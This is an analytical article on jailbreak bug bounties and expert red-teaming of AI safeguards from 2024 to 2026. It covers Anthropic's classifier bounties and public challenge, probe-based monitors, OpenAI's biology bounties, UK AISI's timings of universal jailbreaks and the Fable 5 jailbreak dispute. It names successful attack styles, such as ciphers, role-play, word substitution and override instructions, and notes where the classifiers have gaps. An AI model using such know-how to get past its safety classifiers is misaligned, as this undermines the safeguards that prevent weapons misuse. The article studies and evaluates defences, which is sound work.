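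Nobody found a universal jailbreak, so the researchers couldn't report a time per failure the way Ziegler's team had. For Anthropic's later bounties, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries instead of hours.

### A system that refused 44% of traffic

The closed bounty's most serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers had deliberately chosen strict thresholds. The prototype's permitted list was also less developed than the later version's, which probably raised the refusal rate further.

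A classifier this strict makes an attacker's work much harder, since even a well-disguised question may look like one of the many harmless ones it blocks. The bounty therefore shows that a system can withstand 183 motivated people for two months if its developers accept a refusal rate too high for any commercial service. It doesn't show how the same classifiers would have done with a tolerable refusal rate, and the researchers didn't repeat the bounty under that condition.

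### Replaying the attacks

The researchers also ran a smaller test, in which they tried a random 10% of the queries from the bounty on several versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

| System | Share of replayed queries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Claude with its usual training to refuse | about 14% |
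| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

In this sample, Claude's refusal training stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model. The input classifier stopped most of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of what remained.

A model with no training to refuse gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. According to the researchers, this was because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the model often answered a different question. Attackers facing an unguarded model would have asked their questions directly. The first two rows are therefore a poor measure of how easy those systems are to attack, and the table probably understates how much difference the classifiers made.

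Sharma's team also replayed the sample against an improved system with the same constitution as the prototype. The improved system let fewer attacks through and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. If it did as well against new attacks, the team would have removed nearly all of the over-refusal without weakening security.

The replay can't establish that, because the attacks were written for the prototype. Let $A_f$ be the attacks people write when they face system $f$. Replaying them on an improved system $g$ measures

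$$\Pr(x \text{ succeeds against } g \mid x \in A_f)$$

while a new round would measure

$$\Pr(x \text{ succeeds against } g \mid x \in A_g)$$

Participants attacking the prototype abandoned approaches it blocked and developed the ones that got through. They would have adapted to the improved system in the same way, exploiting its weaknesses, including any that the prototype didn't have. The improved system refuses far less traffic, so it allows many more wordings, and participants had no reason to explore those that the prototype was sure to block.

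The hate speech rounds give an idea of how large the difference can be. The model that annotators attacked in the fourth round did very well on the first round's test, but they fooled it with more than a quarter of their new entries. Bowman and Dahl's objection to adversarial tests also applies, since the improved system may merely have different weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues caution that the result may not be fully representative, because nobody had targeted the improved system.

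To test a version of the classifiers that guarded only against chemical weapons, the researchers used software to generate 10,000 jailbreak prompts, some in styles absent from the classifiers' training. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. This test covered a wider range of disguises than the replay did, but the software combined known tricks and didn't adapt when blocked, so Anthropic needed human attackers again.

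### The public challenge

On 3 February 2025, the day it published these results, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a complaint that the company was getting the public to do its work for nothing. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

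Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. The Decoder reported that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said on 9 February that someone had passed every level but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. One team had found one by the end of the challenge. In its account of the challenge, Anthropic classes a second winner's method as borderline universal, because it involved feeding the model parts of the answer to the last question and changing the prompt for some of the other questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says that the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

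The most successful attacks used codes and ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, or prompt instructions meant to override the system's own. Anthropic's published method explicitly trains the input classifier to block codes and ciphers. If the challenge used the same rule, the problem was in the training examples or in what the classifier learned from them, and adding another line to the constitution would not have helped.

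The list of questions had a problem at the first level, where reasonable people could disagree about whether a classifier that allowed an answer had failed. Willison quotes the question, which asked about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent. The published constitution doesn't include precautions among its forbidden topics, and the instructions for writing the rubrics treat safety advice as generally harmless unless it concerns the most tightly controlled chemicals. When Willison put the same question to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it answered at once and added a disclaimer.

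The published figure of 339 participants covers only people who passed at least one level. They account for over 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours. Altogether, 13,960 people tried the challenge, in more than 800,000 chats. The four winners are 1.2% of the 339 and 0.03% of everyone who tried, many of whom were probably just curious.

| | Closed bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
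| Open to | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| People counted | 183 (at least 15 queries and 3 blocks) | 339 (passed at least one level) |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback on answers | Usually one retry per report | Automatic grading during the attack |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | About 3,700 |
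| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | Not published |
| Answered every question | Nobody | Four participants or teams |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Anthropic's account gives no refusal rate for the system used in the challenge, but it does give one for the updated chemical-weapons system in the paper. That system's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which wasn't statistically significant. The two systems were probably the same or very similar, since both guarded the same model against chemical-weapons misuse.

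Anthropic may have made the system easier to break by making it usable, but the rules also changed. Participants in the challenge could test an idea, see the grade and adjust the idea within minutes, which Anthropic says made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. They also had two fewer questions to answer, and about twice as many people took part, even by the narrower count.

The grader also made mistakes, though they seem to have had little effect. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. The company also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

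The two results are compatible with equally strong systems. If hours of attack were independent, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,242 hours would be consistent with a rate of about one every 1,100 hours. The challenge's rate was lower, at one in about 3,700 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced the system's successor in 2026, mentions a single bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found", alongside the 0.38% figure. That description fits the public challenge and omits the closed bounty, which had no universal jailbreaks and a 44% refusal rate.

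## Repeated bounties and redesigned classifiers, 2025–2026

Anthropic opened another bounty in May 2025, three months after its public challenge, and soon made the arrangement permanent. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated, unreleased classifiers on a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It brought back participants from the 2024 bounty and let others apply for an invitation. The bounty closed on 18 May, and by 22 May Anthropic was moving participants to a new one for the classifiers on its new model, Claude Opus 4.

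### The standing programme

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the rules as of March 2026. Anyone can apply at any time, and Anthropic chooses whom to admit. Participants get free access to a copy of its most advanced public model with the current classifiers, along with a set of harmful questions about biology. The questions no longer cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A new universal jailbreak earns up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers it elicits are. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies.

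The bounties of 2024 and early May 2025 tested classifiers before their release. Anthropic uses the standing programme mainly to find weaknesses in classifiers already in use, though it occasionally adds a campaign against an unreleased version. It also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and to give people one official place to report jailbreaks already circulating.

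This makes the programme good for finding weaknesses early but poor for measuring progress. The target changes whenever Anthropic updates the model or the classifiers, so a year with fewer reports could reflect better classifiers, harder questions or fewer participants. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the questions, classifier details and even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

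In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the bounty programme may become less effective if universal jailbreaks turn out to be worth more to other buyers than the programme pays. The company therefore looks for signs of jailbreaks on black markets and regularly counts the programme's active participants.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a separate programme covering cyberattacks at the end of June, when the company knew of no universal jailbreak of that model. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks reported to the programme. The scale gives some credit to partial jailbreaks, which partly answers Willison's complaint about the 2025 challenge. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond what their existing tools allow, works on more kinds of task, needs less effort to turn into an attack or is easier to find.

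Scores on this scale will be hard to compare over time, because existing tools keep improving. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

### A classifier that checks both sides

Further attacks on the 2025 system showed that judging answers apart from their questions left gaps. Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much exploiting weaknesses like these degraded the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions on a graduate-level science test correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive worse advice than the model could otherwise give. The difference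 between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that people could find others that degrade the answers less.

An output classifier that checks only the answer has to give the same words the same score, even if they are harmless after one question and dangerous after another. Adding successful attacks to the training data can't fully fix this.

The first improvement, the exchange classifier, solves this problem without special training. The team found that its ordinary input classifier worked well when it also received the answer. But the exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

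### Making it cheaper

Cunningham's team reduced the cost with a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two classifiers per exchange and $q$ is the share of traffic that the first sends on, then

$$\text{average cost} = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore about 43% of what running the large classifier on everything would have required. The researchers also built the large classifier from a newer model and ran it more efficiently, and the complete system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

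The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only leads to a second check. Missed attacks are more serious, because the larger classifier never checks those exchanges. The team therefore set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming.

The final system replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses calculations that the guarded model is already making. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

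$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the combined list of activations at token $t$, and the probe learns $w$ and $b$. A high $z_t$ means the exchange is probably harmful. For one open model, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

They also changed how training treats the harmless beginning of a harmful answer. The 2025 output classifier had learned to give such openings a high score. The probe's training averages the scores over 16 tokens and then weights each position's penalty by

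$$\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an answer are −4, 0 and 4. The weights are then about 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.98, so nearly all of the penalty depends on the third point. If the exchange is harmful, the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no cost. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the third point brings a heavy penalty, as it should, because one high score is enough to stop an answer.

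When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also checks it, and the system combines their scores with nearly equal weight. This works better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also says a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. In the published tests, attackers who could adapt faced the probe only when it was combined with a classifier, so the claim is largely untested for the probe alone.

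### Four systems compared

The researchers ran bounties against four systems. The "2025 design" in the table is their updated version of the separate input and output classifiers. A vulnerability again counted as high-risk only if it worked on at least six of eight questions. The confidence intervals are exact Poisson intervals, calculated as if vulnerabilities occurred independently and at a constant rate.

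| | 2025 design | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Probe and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Found per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.010–0.032 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.0001–0.028 |
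| Running cost (2025 design = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Refusals of real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and almost certain, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, which it had measured on a different model and different traffic. Compared with the 2025 design in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it. These figures also come from different models and periods, so small differences between them mean little.

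An overall refusal rate also doesn't show whose requests are refused. In a separate test, Cunningham's team found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, even though the researchers had set them all to refuse the same share of general conversations. If the final system does the same, biologists and chemists may notice little of the improvement.

### Has the system become harder to break?

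The discovery rate fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, a nearly fourfold drop, but all four confidence intervals overlap. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with about 3.7 expected at the 2025 design's rate.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are the same, so it is better to compare the systems directly. Attackers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first and last systems together, and the last system received 22% of the combined queries. If both were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of belonging to the last system. The probability that it would have at most one of the 14 is

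$$0.78^{14} + 14 \times 0.22 \times 0.78^{13} \approx 0.15$$

Chance alone would therefore produce a result this favourable about one time in seven.

The evidence is stronger for exchange classifiers, which check the answer together with the question and are used in all three later systems. Together, these systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand, less than half the rate of the 2025 design. If the true rates were equal, a result this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that exchange classifiers help, but there is almost no evidence that any of the three later designs is more secure than the others.

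Even these calculations are too generous, because neither the queries nor the vulnerabilities are independent. Several reports may exploit the same flaw. Thirteen independent events are consistent with a true average between about half and 1.7 times the observed count. If the 13 vulnerabilities came from five separate ideas, that range would widen to between about a third and 2.3 times.

The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. To exclude people who used their access for other purposes, the researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked by the classifiers. The classifier under test therefore partly determines the denominator of its own score, and the count would omit a skilled attacker who rarely triggered a block.

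The rules changed between the second and third bounties as well:

- Participants no longer had to use credits for their queries.
- The organisers replaced four of the eight questions and gave out the old ones, with their grading rubrics, for practice.
- The top reward rose to $35,000, with a bonus for answers that had at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail.
- Attacks that answered fewer questions earned less than before.

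People send more queries when they are free, which lowers the discovery rate even if the system is no stronger. Smaller rewards for partial success could also lower it, because someone whose attack gets answers to six questions has less reason to report it. The practice material probably raised the rate, since the team found that it improved the quality of reports. The new questions could have raised or lowered it, since the questions in the 2024 bounty varied widely in difficulty.

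The fairest comparisons are therefore between bounties with the same rules. Attackers found two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and 13 in the 2025 design, but the difference could easily be luck. If both had the same underlying vulnerability rate, a result that favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. Attackers found one vulnerability in the final system and five in the cascade, and a result that favourable to the final system would occur about 51% of the time if the rates were equal.

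The guarded models also differed. Cunningham's team doubts that this matters much, because earlier work had found that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on its classifiers. That argument is weaker for the final system, because its probe uses the guarded model's own activations.

### Hours of attack

Discovery times did not improve steadily either. Four of the attacks on the 2025 design got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the one in the final system took 30.

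The paper counts those 30 hours in the final system's favour because no other system had a longer minimum discovery time. But the minimum depends heavily on how many vulnerabilities people find. If discovery times averaged 30 hours and followed an exponential distribution, which engineers often use for waiting times, the quickest of 13 discoveries would take about 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30.

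Using the first bounty's method with five-minute intervals, the researchers estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system. This total may omit time spent thinking between queries, while the 30 hours is the finder's own estimate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The total implies about 114 queries an hour, or one every half minute. Software probably sent many of them, which is another reason not to treat each query as a separate attempt.

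One vulnerability in 1,736 hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from one every 310 hours to one every 69,000 hours.

### A bounty with no winner

Nobody got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and Anthropic says that no universal jailbreak of it has been found. But the paper first defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight. It might well qualify as universal under that definition, although the paper doesn't show whether it worked consistently.

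If the stricter definition is right, no one won the bounty in 1,736 hours. The rule of three from the first section then gives an upper limit on the rate of about one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. Ten people working full time could put in 580 hours in less than two weeks.

This limit applies only to people like the participants. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts broke the two-stage cascade with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had sent the same system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, although the weaknesses were there throughout the bounty.

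A bounty with no winner suggests that a universal jailbreak takes more skill, time or equipment than most participants were willing to commit for the reward. It doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists, or that better-equipped attackers would fail. The paper reports no comparable attack by outside experts on the final system, so that system's clean record may partly reflect who tested it.

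Whether the extra effort would stop a dangerous person depends on how much time they have. In its February risk report, Anthropic expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon with a model's help would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A person prepared to spend months on the project might not give up after 100 hours of failed jailbreaks, though they may lack the experts' skill.

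### Testing on attackers the classifier has never met

Running a new bounty takes a long time, so Cunningham's team compared versions of the probe on stored attacks. All of these attacks came from people whose attacks had not been used to train any classifier.

Holding out all of a person's attacks matters because they resemble each other. If an attacker sent 500 variations on an idea and the researchers put a random fifth of them in the test set, about 400 near-copies would remain in the training set, and a classifier could do well on the test by recognising that person's phrasing. Cunningham's team gives no separate scores for attackers seen in training, so it is unclear how much difference the precaution made.

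The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching the larger of the two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone. The researchers trained the probe on only about a quarter of their data because adding more no longer improved its performance against unfamiliar attackers. They could still improve the probe by using every layer of the model instead of a few, and by using both the averaging and the weighting described above in training.

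The test has some weaknesses. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores that worked best on the test set itself, which makes the result look better, although equal weights did almost as well. They also counted an attack as stopped even if the system flagged it only near the end of the answer, when harmful details might already have appeared. The attacks also predated the test, so nobody could adapt them to the probe.

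The test contains only attacks, so it can't measure boundary generalization either. The probe's extra false alarms on harmless scientific requests suggest that this is a concern.

### From reports to repairs

A bounty makes a system safer only if the developer fixes what participants find. By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that bounty participants and outside testers had reported since May 2025, though it admitted that the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

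The company had predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on 10–20% of days or fewer. By February it knew of none that had become public since May 2025. It had also found no private ones while monitoring third-party forums and markets, but acknowledged that it might not have gained access to the places where people share them.

Many of the reported jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so Anthropic thinks that fixes for them may also block others that nobody has reported. The company does not claim to have measured this effect.

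Safeguards can fail for reasons unrelated to how well a classifier recognises harmful text. During development, Cunningham's team found bugs in the surrounding software that could let attackers through even when the classifiers worked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a larger gap. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the classifiers against biological weapons were off for eleven months on contractor traffic. More bounty rounds would not have revealed this, because participants attack a copy of the model with its classifiers on.

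## Bounties at other developers and tests outside them, 2025–2026

In July 2025, OpenAI also began paying outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. It has published the rules of its bounties but apparently none of the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models from most of the leading developers, has published more, including how long its experts took to break some of those models.

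### OpenAI's biology bounties

The first bounty covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered \$25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that, in a new chat, got answers to all ten of the company's biology and chemistry questions. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would win \$10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

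OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and the prizes, but also required that the prompt not set off the company's moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned that bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward.

| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Permanent programme |
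|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Questions to answer | Ten | Ten | Five | Not published |
| Reward for a universal jailbreak | \$25,000 | \$25,000 | \$25,000, later \$50,000 | \$50,000 |
| Prize for using several prompts | \$10,000 | \$10,000 | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI chose the participants each time and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It hasn't said how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. It also hasn't said why it doubled the reward. Perhaps too few good attackers had applied, or a jailbreak of a more capable model was worth more to the company. The permanent programme began with GPT-5.6 and is supposed to continue with later models, but no terms for GPT-6 Astra seem to be public.

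OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for problems such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, but it excludes jailbreaks and refers people who look for them to the private campaigns. Someone who finds a biology jailbreak without having joined one therefore can't count on being paid.

### How the rules shape the evidence

A prize for the first winner discourages everyone else from reporting a complete success. That loses useful information, because duplicate reports help to show how many weaknesses remain. Suppose two groups work separately, one finds 10 weaknesses and the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second group found 40% of what the first group found. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, the total is

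$$\frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20$$

The groups have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, since both groups tend to find the easy ones. This estimate requires people to keep looking after somebody has won.

The number of questions also affects how hard a bounty is to win. A prompt that gets an acceptable answer to each question 80% of the time, independently, will succeed on all ten questions 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. Such a prompt may therefore have been about three times as likely to win the five-question GPT-5.5 bounty as a ten-question one, unless the GPT-5.5 questions were harder. A participant who passes the threshold has no financial reason to find out what else the prompt can do.

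Secrecy makes sense because a published jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, and vetting makes sense because participants are invited to extract dangerous information. But OpenAI's agreements cover all findings and communications as well as the prompts and the model's answers, so participants can't report even that they failed. OpenAI could publish the number of participants, their hours and their success rate without revealing an attack. Vetting also means the results apply only to people who are willing to identify themselves and can convince OpenAI that they are trustworthy.

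### When a skilled attacker stays away

A bounty can only measure the skill of people who find it worth entering. Let $R$ be the reward, $p$ the chance that an attacker finds a universal jailbreak and $q$ the chance that she is first if she does. If she expects to work for $h$ hours and could earn $w$ an hour elsewhere, then

$$\text{expected payoff} = p\,q\,R - w\,h$$

Consider a hypothetical security consultant who could earn \$200 an hour. She expects to need 100 hours, the time reported by the person who found the only complete attack on Anthropic's exchange classifier. She thinks she has a 50% chance of success and, if she succeeds, a 50% chance of being first.

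| Reward | Expected reward | Expected payoff for 100 hours | Longest search worth starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$25,000 for the first finder | \$6,250 | −\$13,750 | 31 hours |
| \$50,000 for the first finder | \$12,500 | −\$7,500 | 63 hours |
| \$50,000 for every finder | \$25,000 | \$5,000 | 125 hours |

The consultant would skip the first two bounties and enter the third. If nobody wins the first, that might show that people like her need more than about 31 hours to find a jailbreak, but not whether they need 40 hours or 4,000.

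Real attackers are less predictable. They can give up early if nothing works, so trying takes less effort, and some enjoy the challenge. People attacked Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025 before the company had offered any money. A reputation for breaking famous models also has some value, but participants who have signed OpenAI's agreement can't publish their attacks to earn one.

As safeguards improve, $p$ falls and $h$ rises. Unless the reward also rises, the people who could earn the most elsewhere leave first. The developer then receives fewer reports, both because the system is harder to break and because fewer people are trying to break it.

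### Timing the experts

UK AISI's red team avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on prizes. Its staff attack a system until they find a universal jailbreak, which they define as a method that works on a range of harmful requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. They had found one in every system they had tested by December 2025, when UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

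The best-known result compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. Breaking the first took an expert 10 minutes with an already public attack, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two attacks worked about equally well.

This is roughly a 40-fold increase, but it rests on one timing per system. Luck plays a large part in how long a search takes. If search times follow an exponential distribution and the two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

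$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{T_2}{T_1} \ge r\right) = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

For $r = 42$ this is 2.3%. That would be fairly strong evidence if researchers had chosen the two systems in advance, but UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems and presented this pair as an example. A group of 30 equally strong systems would very likely include two whose times differed this much by chance.

The type of attack is better evidence of progress than the ratio. The first system could be broken with a method anyone could look up, but breaking the second required an expert to invent a new one. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do the same.

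Xander Davies of the institute's red team called expert time "a pretty rough metric" in a talk that month. Davies (2025) also gave figures in *State of Jailbreaks* that show how narrow the progress was. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Getting past the safeguards on recent models from different companies took from about half an hour to five hours.

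Months of work on biology therefore did little to protect that model against other harmful requests, much as Wallace's twenty rounds did not improve results on unfamiliar passages. This is partly because some companies build classifiers for a single subject. UK AISI also suggests that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to guard, because a classifier can block more of it without annoying many people.

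More capable models aren't much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a graduate-level science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers.

### Attackers with inside help

In May 2025 the institute began testing the biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated attacks on prototypes, much like those in the early research rounds. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports.

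OpenAI gave the institute's experts help that no ordinary attacker would get. It showed them its internal policy and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, gave them versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and stopped its system from banning their accounts. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more time than the experts did in these tests.

Account bans may matter more than the number of hours. By the end, the experts needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and their attempts triggered the moderation system many times. A real attacker who did the same would probably be banned before finishing. Bounties that judge only the final prompt don't measure this protection, though it would be weaker against someone who can keep opening new accounts.

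Some of the faults the institute found were in the product's configuration, not in how well a classifier recognises harmful text. They let harmful material in or out without any moderation, and OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. Unless it kept some of them out of training, that measurement is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle new attacks. The better evidence is that the institute kept attacking the updated systems and concluded that they had become substantially stronger.

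### Cyberattack safeguards in 2026

The institute hasn't published a second trends report, so the newer timings come from tests of individual models, which mostly concern help with cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every harmful cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that an AI agent completes in many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

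Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, lasted about as long. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited by CNAS, the institute took hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions and days to extend it to long agent tasks. The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing before release. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

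The six-hour figure is for security and the seven-hour figure from 2025 was for biology, so comparing them doesn't show that progress has stopped. Security is also harder to guard, since defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The 2026 tests do show that developers can release a new model with safeguards that experts break within a day. OpenAI says, based on internal and external testing, that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than the main GPT-5.6 model, but no outside figure for expert time seems to be public.

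### The claims against Claude Fable 5

Members of the public started claiming jailbreaks of Fable 5 almost as soon as Anthropic released it. A well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that he had bypassed only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers. Anthropic added that some of the answers came from another model and that the rest contained only public information. The other model may have been the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which receives the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag. The article mentions no independent check of either side's account.

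Another vendor, 0DIN, claimed that eleven jailbreaks it already had worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's release. 0DIN sells protection against such attacks, and nobody seems to have confirmed the number.

A report by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or its underlying model, Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic as saying the company had 90 minutes to comply. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a senior official's complaint about how Anthropic had responded to problems with the release.

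In its public statement, Anthropic described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak that involved asking the model to fix flaws in a particular program, and said that other widely available models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The strongest outside support for Anthropic's account came from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response was out of proportion. However, she was judging the written Amazon report, which Anthropic had chosen to show her, and Axios doesn't say that she repeated the tests. Two weeks later, CNAS considered the severity unresolved and recommended a permanent government process for reproducing reported jailbreaks and trying them on other companies' models.

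Much of this dispute was about where the boundary should be. Under the policy Anthropic published afterwards, Fable 5 should block requests to find software flaws that other widely available models would miss, but finding flaws those models can also find is considered low-risk. Whether a request should be blocked therefore depends on how hard the flaw is to find and what competing models can do at the time, which can differ between two requests with the same wording. A classifier can't reliably distinguish such requests from the text alone, however many attacks it is trained on.

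Anthropic responded partly by blocking more requests. It had already set a larger "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so the classifiers deliberately stop many requests that are probably harmless. Before bringing the model back, the company trained a new classifier on the reported technique and said that it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes the company's admission that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure is for a known attack, and variants may still get through more often, as they did in Peng's experiments.

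### Two ways to read the rising cost

This record can be read as evidence that safeguards have improved. Committed experts needed seven hours to break a newer system, and in the OpenAI tests the experts had more help than a criminal would have. A delay is useful even if every system eventually breaks. UK AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so nobody can keep a dangerous ability guarded forever. Strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare before that ability becomes cheap and widely available.

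The other reading is that developers have become better at stopping the attackers they invited. Bounty participants accept the rules and think the reward is worth their time, and companies fix what the participants find. Automated attacks by UK AISI and Franco (2026) have also broken heavily defended models, so rounds of human attack may miss what a determined attacker with good software would find.

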